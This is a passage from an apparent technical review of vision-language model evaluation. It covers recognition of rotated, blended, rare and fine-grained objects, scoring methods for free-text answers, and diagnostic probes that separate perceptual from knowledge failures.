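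For each picture, viewers chose between the correct name and a wrong one that EfficientNet had scored highly, so guessing would score 50%. They first saw the picture for 40 or 150 milliseconds, then a flickering pattern that cut off further processing. Later they saw the picture again with no time limit and took two seconds on average.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
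| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The classifiers did almost perfectly on the same 3D models in upright poses, so the artificial look of the pictures can't explain their errors. Gemini's result shows that a 2024 model could already match people on this test, though the team couldn't tell whether this came from different training data or a different way of processing the picture. Vision-language models also had the two names available while processing the picture, as people did when they had no time limit. A viewer who can't make out an object may recognize it once somebody suggests "stretcher". The plain classifiers couldn't use the names as a hint, because the team only compared their scores for the two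 names.

The selection of pictures somewhat exaggerates the classifiers' weakness. The classifiers averaged 80.0% on poses that EfficientNet had recognized and 54.2% on poses it had got wrong. The second group makes up nearly half of the rotated pictures, but EfficientNet fails on only about 14.5% of random poses. Weighting the two groups by how often they occur among random poses gives a rough accuracy of 76%, which is higher than the 67% on the selected pictures but still far below people's accuracy.

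With only 40 milliseconds, people scored about as badly as the classifiers, but on different pictures. To measure this, the team compared how often two viewers were both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two viewers are each right 70% of the time, they should agree by chance on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the pictures. If they actually agree on 79%, κ is (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.5. The classifiers' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with people's errors.

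One rotated picture showed a stretcher, which the classifiers called a matchstick. Most people got it right even at 40 milliseconds. The team suspects that the classifiers relied on the stretcher's thin legs, which resemble matches, while people went by the overall structure. People did worse with a jellyfish, which at a glance resembles a lampshade in shape and colour, whereas the classifiers could use the fine pattern on its body. This explanation fits both cases, but it is still a guess because the team didn't change the details and the structure separately.

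### Generating a blend of two categories

Image generators can also produce objects that belong partly to two categories. In the duck-to-rabbit series, a single number controlled the mix of two phrases' embeddings. *RMLer* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three common failures in fusing two objects. One category may dominate, so that a frog mixed with a hog is mostly a frog. The two objects may merely overlap, as in a picture of a pineapple and a kangaroo. Or the generator may draw two separate objects, such as an owl next to a snail.

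Their own method lets a small neural network choose many mixing weights, one for each column of the embedding. The generator draws a picture from the mixture, and a program cuts out the object and compares it with ordinary pictures of the two categories. The comparison uses CLIP, which here measures how similar two pictures are. The network then receives a reward:

R = (S₁ + S₂) − α × |S₁ − S₂|

S₁ and S₂ are the similarities to the two categories, and α sets the penalty for being more similar to one than the other. With α = 1, for example, a blend with similarities of 0.72 and 0.70 has a reward of 1.42 − 0.02 = 1.40. One with 0.95 and 0.55 has a higher total similarity but a reward of only 1.50 − 0.40 = 1.10. Training adjusts the network to increase the reward. Afterwards, the program keeps only pictures whose similarities both exceed 0.63 and differ by less than 0.05, and picks the one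 with the highest total.

The team tried this on 400 pairs of categories, with films, games and design in mind. An evaluator could use the results as in-between objects, but as with the duck-to-rabbit series, people's answers are a better guide than the mixture, because a blend that is balanced according to CLIP may look like a plain owl to people.

Image generators also tend to produce typical objects when asked for altered ones. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. A person has to check each picture, or the test will include ordinary objects labelled with the wrong answers.

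### Asking how a blend would move or eat

An evaluator can ask what an invented object would do, even though it may have no agreed name. For *VisionTrap*, Saadat, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected 300 pictures of impossible scenes, fictional characters and animals fused with objects, and wrote five questions for each picture. The questions about the fused animals covered how the body works and how the creature eats, moves, communicates and survives. For example, one question about a partly mechanical horse is what it consumes to keep its machinery running.

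The team considers all these questions unanswerable, so the only correct reply is to abstain, which the model does by returning the number 5. In one version of the test, the model also sees four answers, all of them deliberately implausible. In the other version there are none. This is how often four models abstained on the fused animals:

| Model | With four answers to choose from | Without them |
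|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.6% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.0% | 69.6% |
| LLaVA 7B | 3% | 97.2% |

A model that always abstained would get a perfect score on the unanswerable questions, and LLaVA nearly always abstained. When Saadat and colleagues gave it 1,000 ordinary questions that did have answers, it abstained on 97.2% of them. Gemini abstained on only about 15% of the ordinary questions, compared with about 60% of the unanswerable ones, so unlike LLaVA it distinguished between the two. The prompt's wording may also have encouraged LLaVA to abstain. The prompt asked for an option number even when it listed no answers, and 5 was the only number in it.

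The scoring also penalizes some good replies. One of the team's examples of a failed answer gave the justification that "the premise of the question is nonsensical". That is a reasonable response to a question about a mechanical horse's diet, but it counts as a failure unless the model also returns 5.

A more basic problem is that some of these questions have sensible answers. If a horse has an engine, it presumably needs fuel, and if it has wheels, it can probably roll. Someone who had never seen an Amphicar could look at its wheels and propellers and work out how it moves on land and in water. Evaluators hope to find this kind of reasoning about unfamiliar objects, but VisionTrap marks it wrong. The version with options is fairer, because abstaining is easier to defend when the only alternatives are four bad answers.

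A better test would mix these questions with answerable ones about the same pictures and accept any answer that follows from the visible parts. Where it is debatable whether an answer follows, people's answers could again serve as the standard.

### When the usual answer is a sensible guess

Critics of tests that use altered pictures can object that dogs almost never have five legs. In a real photograph, what looks like a fifth leg is much more likely to be a tail, a shadow or part of another dog. A model that answers "four" may therefore be making good use of prior knowledge about dogs.

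Bayes' rule shows when this is reasonable:

odds of five legs after looking = odds before looking × (chance of this evidence with five legs / chance of this evidence with four)

Suppose that one dog photograph in a million shows five legs, and that the details a model picks up are 1,000 times as likely with five legs as with four. The odds are still 1,000 to 1 in favour of four. For a viewer who sees the legs much more clearly, the evidence might be 100 million times as likely with five legs, making the odds 100 to 1 in favour of five. So "four" can be the best guess for a model that sees the legs poorly. If that explains the model's answer, its poor view is a real weakness, because people see the extra leg clearly within two seconds.

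If models give the usual answer only because odd animals are rare, telling them that an animal is odd should make them much more accurate. Vo and colleagues tested this on two models. They showed each model an example with four legs and another with five, and added a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of usual answers from o4-mini fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but it was right only 8.30% of the time, so it still couldn't count the legs even when it stopped giving the usual answer.

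GPT-4.1 improved from 9.52% to 60.81% with the same help. It may have been counting, but the improvement is weaker evidence of that than it looks, because 68 of the 91 animals are mammals with five legs. A model that always copied "5" from the example would have scored about 75%.

The other part of the objection is that manufactured pictures are unlike anything a model will be shown in use. This is a fair criticism of an owl fused with a snail, but less so of a stretcher seen from an odd angle, and it doesn't apply to the real pickup truck that two Waymo cars hit in Phoenix. Unedited photographs of three-legged dogs would also test whether a model counts the visible legs or gives the usual answer of four, provided that the fourth leg isn't just hidden.

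Any such test also needs images of ordinary animals with low-hanging tails or with another animal's legs visible behind them. Otherwise a developer could raise a model's score by making it more likely to report extra legs, even though it would then report them on normal dogs too.

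## Rare and fine-grained categories in current vision-language models

A model can also fail on an object that isn't strange, because the object's category is narrow or rare. Most people can tell an albatross from a sparrow, but few can tell a black-footed albatross from a Laysan albatross. An evaluator needs to know how often models fail on objects that are merely obscure before blaming a failure on an object's strangeness.

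### Birds, dogs and aircraft

FG-BMK tests models on narrow categories, with 1.01 million questions about 280,000 images. The extended version, *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), takes its images from 13 older collections, which cover 200 bird species, 120 dog breeds, 196 cars and 100 aircraft variants, among other things. The newest models tested are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in the first version (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025).

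The team wrote yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions at several levels of detail, with wrong options close to the right one. The coarsest questions might ask whether an animal is a bird or an insect, and the finest might ask which species of albatross it is. InternVL3, an open model from 2025, chose correctly 99.8% of the time between classes such as birds and insects, 90.8% between genera of birds, and only 61.2% between species of the same genus. On yes-or-no questions about species it scored 62.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Yu and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also struggle to separate closely related species, and their graphs show the same decline, though without exact figures.

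The difficulty of narrow categories varies by subject. Qwen2.5-VL, another open model from 2025, picked the right name for 74.0% of the birds, 96.7% of the dogs and 94.8% of the aircraft. It may have learned more about dogs and aircraft, or the wrong options for those two subjects may have been easier to rule out.

Telling two species apart usually means noticing small features, so the team also asked about those. The two Gemini models, which are roughly a generation apart, did as follows on birds:

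| Feature | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of various parts | 47.2% | 61.2% |
| Pattern | 56.1% | 65.0% |
| Shape | 48.8% | 47.2% |
| Bill length | 71.8% | 86.0% |
| Overall size | 52.7% | 55.9% |

The newer model is much better than the older one at colour but no better at shape. It is worse on the shape of birds' tails, at 23.5% compared with 32.1%. An Amphicar differs from other convertibles mainly in shape, but nobody has shown that models that have trouble with the shape of birds' tails also have trouble with the shape of vehicle hulls.

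The wording of a question can lower accuracy more than the narrowness of the category does. Yu and colleagues added false hints to questions, such as "the bird in the image seems to be a black-footed albatross". On yes-or-no questions about birds, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 28.7%. The model also followed false hints about objects it could recognize. On a collection of everyday objects, its yes-or-no accuracy fell from 97.8% to 50.8%, even though it still picked the right name from a list 98.4% of the time when given the same kind of hint. A wrong answer to a leading question is therefore weak evidence that the model can't recognize the object.

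### Famous and obscure things

FG-BMK mostly gives the model a name to accept or reject. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a test from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, requires the model to produce the name itself. Its 3,500 questions cover landmarks, products, vehicles, animals and other things, from the world-famous to the very obscure. Each question asks for the specific name of one thing in a picture, so "dog" counts as wrong if the picture shows a Bichon Frise.

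To sort the questions by difficulty, the team gave them to five leading models. They removed the questions that all five answered correctly, along with a random selection of the other easy ones. In the finished test, 31% of the questions are easy, 41% are medium and 28% are hard, meaning that none of the five models answered them correctly. People then rechecked the hard questions to make sure that the models had failed because the thing shown was rare, rather than because of a poor picture or a wrong label.

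| Model | Correct, all subjects except people | Score on vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 45.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9% | 39.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8% | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | 30.7 |
| GPT-4o | 22.2% | 26.2 |

The vehicle score differs slightly from plain accuracy because it gives a model some credit for declining to answer instead of guessing wrong. The team left people out of the overall figure because several companies' models refuse to identify them.

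These results date from January 2026, and companies have released stronger models since. More recent scores exist for some small models, such as the 20.5% that Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured for Qwen3.5-9B in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*. That is close to GPT-4o's score, although the two teams did not use identical procedures.

The team had removed many easy questions, so Gemini 3 Pro's score of 47% does not mean that it can name only half of what people ordinarily photograph. The two top-scoring models, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi, may also have had a small advantage. Gemini 3 Pro checked every question for clarity before it was included, which may have removed some pictures that it could not match to their labels. Kimi and GPT suggested some of the things to ask about.

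Most of the models rarely declined to answer. Gemini 3 Pro attempted 99.4% of the questions and got more than half of those wrong. GPT-5.1 declined most often, at 16.3%, but was right on only 29.3% of the questions it attempted. So when shown something obscure, a model usually gives a confident wrong name or a vague one, and evaluators have to decide how to count each.

### Scoring answers in free text

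The simplest rule is to look for the recorded label in the model's answer. It marks "sofa" wrong when the label is "couch". It also marks "trash can" right when the label is "can". Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, therefore compared that rule with three others, using 13 models and ten collections of pictures:

- Text inclusion checks whether the answer contains the label.
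- Llama inclusion asks a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, whether the answer fits the label.
- Semantic similarity uses a text encoder to measure how close the whole answer is in meaning to the label, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Concept similarity does the same for each part of the answer and keeps the highest value, so that "a photo of a sofa in a room" doesn't lose marks for the room.

The scoring method greatly affects results for narrow categories. When Qwen2-VL 7B, a 2024 model, was asked to identify specific cars and aircraft, 0.8% of its answers contained the label, but Llama accepted 63.0% of them. Most of the accepted answers were presumably true but general, such as "car" for a particular make, model and year.

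Conti and colleagues combine two of the measures to separate vague answers from wrong ones. They call an answer correct and specific if Llama accepts it and its concept similarity is at least 0.6. An accepted answer with lower similarity is correct but generic, like "dog" for a pug. A rejected answer with high similarity is wrong but specific, like "pomeranian" for a pug, and one with low similarity is wrong and generic. The team acknowledge that the 0.6 threshold is arbitrary. An answer can also be close in meaning to the right one and still be wrong. For a picture of a caprese salad, the wrong answer "creamy sauce" had a higher similarity than the correct answer "food".

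Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision–Language Models*, take a more principled approach. They place both the answer and the label on a tree of categories and count how much of the route from the top the two have in common. A small tree for vehicles might contain these routes:

- thing → vehicle → amphibious vehicle → amphibious car → Amphicar
- thing → vehicle → land vehicle → car → convertible
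- thing → vehicle → watercraft → boat → speedboat
- thing → container → teapot

For one picture, the two measures are

hierarchical precision = steps shared by both routes / steps in the answer's route

hierarchical recall = steps shared by both routes / steps in the label's route

where each category on a route counts as a step, including the top one. Precision falls when the answer includes something false, and recall falls when it leaves out something true. If the label is "Amphicar", which has a route of five steps, the scores are:

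| Answer | Shared steps | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphicar | 5 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Amphibious car | 4 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Vehicle | 2 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Car | 2 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Speedboat | 2 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Teapot | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/5 = 0.20 |

The answer "vehicle" gets full precision because it is true, but low recall because it is vague. To rank models, the team averages each measure over all the pictures and combines the two averages into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

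But "car" loses half its precision in this example, although an Amphicar is a car. The method needs a tree in which every category has one parent, and this tree puts amphibious cars under amphibious vehicles. If the tree put them under "car" instead, the label's route would have six steps, and "car" would score 1.00 for precision and 0.67 for recall. "Boat" would still get only 0.50 and 0.33. The score for an in-between object therefore depends on which parent the tree uses. When Snæbjarnarson and colleagues built a tree from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and found several routes to the same category, they kept the longest and settled ties at random. This rule is harmless for most objects, but it could decide whether a model gets credit for an Amphicar.

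A deep tree can also give wrong answers high scores. In one of the team's illustrations, the label is Stirling Castle and the answer is a castle in France. Both scores are 0.83 because the two castles share nearly all of their routes through the tree. Answering "a mode of transport" for a train scores 1.00 and 0.75.

Each sentence given as an answer must also be matched to a place on the tree. The team placed 416 answers by hand and checked automatic methods against those placements. Exact matching found the right place for 17.5% of the answers. The best method, which combines text matching with a measure of similarity from CLIP, found it for 47.1%, and most of its misses were fairly close.

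Even with this noise, the measures show differences in the kinds of mistakes models make, which exact matching misses. On wildlife photographs, GPT-4 came first of eight models by exact match, but Qwen-VL-Chat had the highest precision, because GPT-4 more often gave a specific name that was wrong. (Both models are now very old.)

### Why models give general names

People give general names too. Rosch found that they usually name things at a middle level of detail, which she called the basic level, so they say "chair" rather than "furniture" or "kitchen chair". Most people would presumably call an Amphicar a car unless they had a reason to be more specific. Nobody concludes that a person who says "chair" lacks the concept of a kitchen chair.

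Vision-language models learned from captions, and people write captions in general words such as "bird." Yu and colleagues found a caption in one model's training data that describes a particular species only as a small brown bird drinking from a puddle. A model that learned from many such captions may well answer "bird" even if it could name the species.

Conti and colleagues tested this by replacing the question they had asked every model, "What type of object is in this image?", with one that asked what type of flower, car or aircraft it was. On average, 12.5% of the generic answers became specific. The share of correct and specific answers rose by 15 percentage points for Qwen2-VL 7B and by 29 for a very small version of LLaVA-OneVision. The new question revealed the general type, but a model that answers "flower" has already identified that. In these cases, the models were able to give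 the narrower name but hadn't done so when asked the original question.

Simply adding "Be specific" made all of the models worse, with more wrong answers of both kinds. For many pictures, the models evidently had no better name to give, and the general answer had kept them from making a mistake. A general answer can be what a user needs. Someone who wants to know whether a mushroom is safe to eat is better off with "a mushroom" than with the name of the wrong species. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues even rewrote a bird classifier's instructions to try to make it give a more general name whenever it was unsure.

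A vague answer is stronger evidence of a gap when the question explicitly asks for the specific name, as *WorldVQA*'s questions do. Zhou and colleagues report that models often answered "flower" when the correct answer was a species. But the model may lack only the name. A birdwatcher on a first trip abroad can describe an unfamiliar duck, pick out others of the same kind and expect it to swim, without knowing its name. If a model answers "vehicle" for an Amphicar, an evaluator can ask what kind of vehicle it is and what the propellers are for before concluding anything about the model's concepts.

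### Which training choices matter

Vision-language models that score about the same on general tests can differ widely in how well they recognize narrow categories. Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, tested 15 models from about 2023 and 2024 on flowers, pets, food and ImageNet's classes. Each question offered the right answer and the four most tempting wrong ones, which the team found using a separate model. CogVLM-Chat and a version of LLaVA-NeXT both averaged nearly 48% on general tests of answering questions about images, but on narrow categories CogVLM-Chat scored 77.3% and LLaVA-NeXT 58.1%.

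To find out why, the team trained 22 versions of a model in the style of LLaVA. In such a model, a small connector turns the vision encoder's output into something the language model can use. Training normally starts with captioned pictures and continues with example questions and answers. The table shows what happened as the team added one change after another:

| Model | Narrow categories | General questions |
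|---|---|---|
| No training on captions | 52.8% | 39.3% |
| + connector trained on captions | 57.9% | 41.2% |
| + stronger language model | 63.0% | 48.3% |
| + stronger vision encoder | 68.0% | 49.5% |
| + language model also trained on captions | 73.4% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2-VL, for comparison | 87.9% | 62.4% |

The stronger language model helped with both kinds of question. The last two changes each added about five points on narrow categories and hardly anything on general questions. The final change left the encoder and the pictures the same. Training both the language model and the connector on the captions, instead of the connector alone, was enough to improve the model's choice of names.

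Detailed captions written by people did no better than captions scraped from the web, and they did slightly worse on narrow categories. One possible reason, which Ghosh and colleagues did not test, is that a detailed caption may describe a flower at length without naming it. Yu and colleagues retrained LLaVA's connector on captions that name the exact bird species, dog breed or car model. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points on birds, 1.1 on dogs and 1.2 on cars, so overly general captions explain only a small part of the problem there.

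Training a model directly on narrow categories works much better but can make it worse at other tasks. When Yu and colleagues trained a finished model further on only narrow categories, it named 83.3% of the birds correctly, but its score on questions about documents fell from 42.4% to 20.4%. Mixing the narrow examples with general ones from the start gave 83.8% on birds and 41.1% on documents.

Ghosh and colleagues' best model still performed far worse than Qwen2-VL. They suspect that the amount of training data explains most of the remaining gap. Their models learned from fewer than a million captioned pictures, or a few hundred million tokens (pieces of text or image), while Qwen2-VL learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. They lacked the resources to test this by training at that scale.

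### How often a category appears in training

The idea that models do best on what appears most often in their training data is older than today's vision-language models. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) tested language models on written facts and found them notably weaker on less popular subjects. The title of a 2024 paper by Udandarao and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, extends the claim to models that handle images: *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data: Pretraining Concept Frequency Determines Multimodal Model Performance*. "Exponential" here means that steady gains in accuracy require many times more examples.

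*WorldVQA* also found that rarer things were harder for models to recognize, according to The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent*. The team compared difficulty with how often each thing appears in real data. The easy and hard questions can't establish this link by themselves, because the team defined "hard" by the models' failures.

Things too new to be in the training data are an extreme case. *Worldwide LiveVQA* consists of questions drawn from news, videos and academic sites between August and December 2025. Without a search tool, 15 leading models did hardly better than chance. Further training on the new material helped models recall it, but the gain shrank when the evaluators reworded the question or rotated or flipped the picture. The models had learned to give the right answer for a familiar picture without learning to recognize the thing reliably.

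All of this evidence is correlational or concerns new material, so rare categories might be hard for some reason other than their rarity. Obscure birds might look more alike, for example. Yu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. On yes-or-no questions, LLaVA was right nearly 90% of the time for some bird species and only about 30% for others. After they trained it further on the same number of pictures of each species, it did well on all of them, so no species was inherently too hard to learn. They found similar unevenness across categories of aircraft, flowers and dogs in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which they could not retrain.

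The experiment shows that equal exposure is enough to remove the differences, but not that unequal exposure caused them. When the team searched LLaVA's training data for the names of the narrow categories, they found almost none. They concluded that the unevenness came from the language model, whose training text covered some species more than others. It could also have come from the vision encoder, which was trained on a separate and much larger collection of captioned pictures before LLaVA's developers used it. In either case, counting captions in a model's final stage of training would not predict which birds it can name. The 30% score is also surprising, because a model that knew nothing about a species should score about 50%. Unless the low score is due to the small number of test pictures per species, LLaVA was systematically giving those birds the wrong name.

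An object's obscurity can be enough to explain why a model fails to name it, however odd the object is. Suppose a model names 95% of common cars, 30% of ordinary-looking cars that are as obscure as amphibious cars, and 10% of amphibious cars. Obscurity then explains 65 points of the 85-point gap between common and amphibious cars, and the mixture of car and boat explains at most the other 20. An Amphicar is best compared with another little-known 1960s convertible that has about as many captioned pictures on the web. Production figures are a poor substitute for picture counts, since people photograph and write about strange cars far more than ordinary cars made in similar numbers.

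A model that fails once to name an object may still have learned the name. Min and colleagues took questions that four recent models answered correctly in some of eight attempts and wrongly in others. In the written reasoning behind a wrong answer, they inserted a distinctive detail from the picture just before the first wrong guess, such as the keys beside Saint Peter in a painting, and let the model continue. This raised the rate of correct answers by 13.3 points more than inserting nothing, while a general description of the picture raised it by only 2.1. The models had learned these names but could not always retrieve them, so an evaluator should ask the same question about a rare object several times, and ask the model to describe the object's visible details, before recording that the model has not learned the name.

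## Whether the model failed to see, to name or to know

Suppose an evaluator shows a model a photograph of an Amphicar and asks which country the car comes from. The model answers "Italy" instead of West Germany. It may have missed the propellers and taken the car for an ordinary Italian convertible. It may have picked up all the visible details without connecting them to the name "Amphicar". Or it may have identified the car correctly but never learned where it was built. A clearer photograph might help in the first case but not in the last, so it is worth finding out which happened.

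### Four tests for one wrong answer

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separate these cases by putting further questions to the same model. (This is a different Vo from the one behind the leg-counting test.) They used questions that require outside knowledge about the thing in a picture, such as where an insect is native, and arranged four tests as a tree:

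1. **Recognition.** The team asks whether the picture shows the true thing, for example a pale tussock moth. It then asks the same about three other things of the same general kind, chosen at random. The model passes only if it says "yes" to the true name and "no" to the other three.
2. **Visual evidence.** The team takes pictures that the model recognized and gradually spoils them with blur, noise, compression and lower resolution. If the model stops recognizing the thing, the first picture at which this happens counts as a "visual-evidence failure". If the model failed on the clear original, the outcome is "unknown entity".
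3. **Answer.** If the model recognized the thing, the team checks its answer to the original question. A correct answer counts as "success".
4. **Factual access.** If that answer was wrong, the team asks again with the thing's name in the question and the picture still in place. A correct answer now means "unrecallable fact", and another wrong one means "unknown fact".

Because the first test includes three extra names, a model that answered at random would pass only one time in 16, and one that always said "yes" would never pass.

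The team removed every question that any of its models could answer with a blank white picture in place of the photograph. That left 4,863 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 2,116 about plants and animals. The four models were open ones with 7 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The table gives the range across them:

| Outcome | Celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings | Plants and animals |
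|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Unknown fact | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |
| Unrecallable fact | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Success, best model | 34.9% | 20.8% |

The table leaves out visual-evidence failures, since the team produced those itself by spoiling pictures.

The recognition test is fairly easy, because a model can tell a tussock moth from a random beetle, wasp and grasshopper without knowing which moth it is. GPT-4o similarly almost never missed an ImageNet label when the alternatives were random. A model that could tell only that the insect was a moth would pass the recognition test, fail the original question, and then answer correctly once given the name. Some of the "unrecallable facts" may therefore be failures of recognition. The "unknown fact" label is more reliable, because the model failed even when given the name.

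Vo and colleagues warn that the labels are operational, not causal. A label records which test the model failed, but doesn't establish why it failed or that the error had only one source. A model that can't recognize an Amphicar and has also never learned where it comes from gets the label "unknown entity", because the tree stops there. The spoiled pictures also represent only some of the ways a photograph can hide something, and don't cover an object seen from an odd angle or an Amphicar whose wheels are under water.

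### Matching the remedy to the fault

If the labels mean anything, they should help someone choose a remedy. The team trained small classifiers to predict the outcome from the model's activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way from its input to its answer. The classifiers made their predictions before the model had written a word. GPT-5 then carried out the remedy that matched the prediction:

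- For a visual-evidence failure, it redrew the picture more clearly.
- For an unknown entity, it named and briefly described the thing.
- For an unrecallable fact, it rewrote the question to include the name that the original model had proposed.
- For an unknown fact, it supplied a few relevant facts.

The original model then answered again, and its accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the question set. Gemma, for example, went from 10.1% to 46.6% on plants and animals.

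These gains are large but weak evidence that the diagnoses were right. In most settings, the biggest share came from questions that the classifiers had marked as unknown facts. A model will usually do better when a stronger model tells it the relevant facts, whatever caused the original error. The gain from rewritten questions is more informative because GPT-5 added no facts to them. To measure what the sorting contributes, an evaluator would have to compare it with giving every question the same help.

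The classifiers also had trouble telling facts the model didn't know from facts it couldn't recall. The best of them averaged only 53.5 out of 100 on this, where guessing scored 49.8. They were excellent at spotting the deliberately spoiled pictures, scoring 97.0 where guessing scored 31.4, though natural flaws may be harder to spot.

### Reading a detail from the activations

Questions put to a model can't show directly whether a visual detail got through to its later layers. For that, researchers use a linear probe, a very simple classifier that they train on the model's activations. If f is the list of activations for one picture, the probe computes

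z = w · f + b

where w is a list of weights, one per activation, and b is a constant. To tell "left" from "right", the probe answers "left" if z is positive and "right" if it is negative. Training on labelled pictures sets w and b. Because the probe can only weigh the activations and add them up, high accuracy on new pictures means that the detail is present in a form that is easy to read. Low accuracy means that the detail is either absent or stored in some more complicated way.

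In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) applied probes to five small models, one of them in two versions. All have fewer than four billion parameters, because a car's computer can't run much larger models. The team used a driving simulator to make sets of pictures that differed in one detail, such as which of a truck's blinkers was on or which way a bicycle was moving. For most details, they trained the probes on 400 pictures per answer and tested them on 50 per answer from a simulated town that wasn't in the training pictures.

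The team then compared each model's own answers with those of a probe on its last layer. If both do badly, the team calls it a perceptual failure, since the detail isn't there to be read. If the probe does well and the model does badly, it is a cognitive failure, since the detail is there and the model doesn't use it. Here are some results for objects five metres away, where guessing would score 50%:

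| Model | Truck's blinker: model, probe | Pedestrian's direction: model, probe | Bicycle's direction: model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 100%, 100% | 50%, 64.9% | 49%, 84.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 100%, 99.9% | 45%, 60.5% | 40%, 75.0% |
| InternVL3.5 | 50%, 99.9% | 53%, 63.0% | 50%, 79.0% |
| DriveFusionQA | 50%, 89.2% | 50%, 66.6% | 50%, 79.4% |

InternVL3.5 performed at chance on the truck's blinker, although a probe could recover the answer from the model's last layer almost without error. Its failure on the pedestrian's direction is closer to a perceptual one, and its failure on the bicycle's direction falls somewhere between the two. Even DriveFusionQA, a model trained for driving, performed at chance on all three. When the truck was 20 metres away or more, the vision encoders no longer kept enough detail to tell which blinker was on, so a failure that is cognitive at five metres becomes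 perceptual farther away.

Unlike the model, a probe gets hundreds of labelled examples of exactly this question, so it could learn to read a pattern that plays no part in the model's answers. To check, Theodoridis and colleagues added the probe's weights, scaled to different strengths, to the model's activations while it described a picture. If the model uses that pattern, its description should change. In one case the description of a truck changed from "left blinker" to "right blinker" and otherwise stayed accurate. Depending on the model, this worked for the blinker in 77% to 100% of the usable cases, where a case counted as a success if any of the strengths worked. It didn't work for direction of movement, so the probes' scores of 75% to 84% on the bicycle are much weaker evidence that the models had information they could have used.

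An apparent cognitive failure can also come from the wording of the question. Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL scored 100% on the blinker when the prompt listed "left" and "right" and asked for one word. When the team asked the question alone and compared the probabilities of the two words, the same models scored 50% and 52%. An evaluator using only the second method would have wrongly diagnosed a cognitive failure in both. The team also found that, under its main method, a model can divide its probability among several spellings of the right answer, leaving a wrong word with the highest probability. This explained some of the gaps between probe and model, but not others.

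### Detail lost on the way into the language model

An earlier study, *Finer* (Kim and Ji, 2024), attributed part of the problem to the connector, or projection layer, between the vision encoder and the language model. Kim and Ji kept the encoder and connector of LLaVA-1.5, an open model, fixed. They trained one small classifier on the encoder's output and another on the connector's output. The second classifier was substantially less accurate on all six collections of fine-grained categories, which included birds, dogs, cars and aircraft.

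The complete model did very badly on such categories. The larger version of LLaVA-1.5 was nearly always right about wildlife at the level of "bird", but named the species correctly only 1.6% of the time. When Kim and Ji replaced the picture with a written list of the species' visible features, the model did better, so it had learned which features go with which name. However, the comparison favours text because the lists, taken from Wikipedia, already gave the distinctive features, and the model seems to have trouble picking those out itself. When given the name of a dragonfly species, GPT-4V listed features such as a blue, banded tail, but when given the photograph it listed six legs and two pairs of wings, which every dragonfly has.

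Later work suggests that the connector is not always the cause of the failure. Theodoridis and colleagues found that it was a strong bottleneck for direction of movement in InternVL3.5 but not in their other models. For counting objects, probe accuracy dipped slightly after the connector in two models and then recovered inside the language model. The connector can't have destroyed information that a later layer recovers from its output, so a drop in accuracy may only mean that the detail has become harder for the probe to read. Theodoridis and colleagues also cite two other teams who found that visual information survives the connector but the language model fails to use it. This fits the gain Ghosh and colleagues got from training the language model as well as the connector on captions.

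### Whether pictures and words can be matched

In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues propose a more general cause. A vision model represents a concept such as "king" as a vector, for instance the average of its vectors for many pictures of kings, and a language model has a vector for the word. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024), sufficiently well-trained models should converge on equivalent representations, whether they learn from pictures or from text. Gideoni's team argues that this won't happen however large the models become, because pictures and words carry different information.

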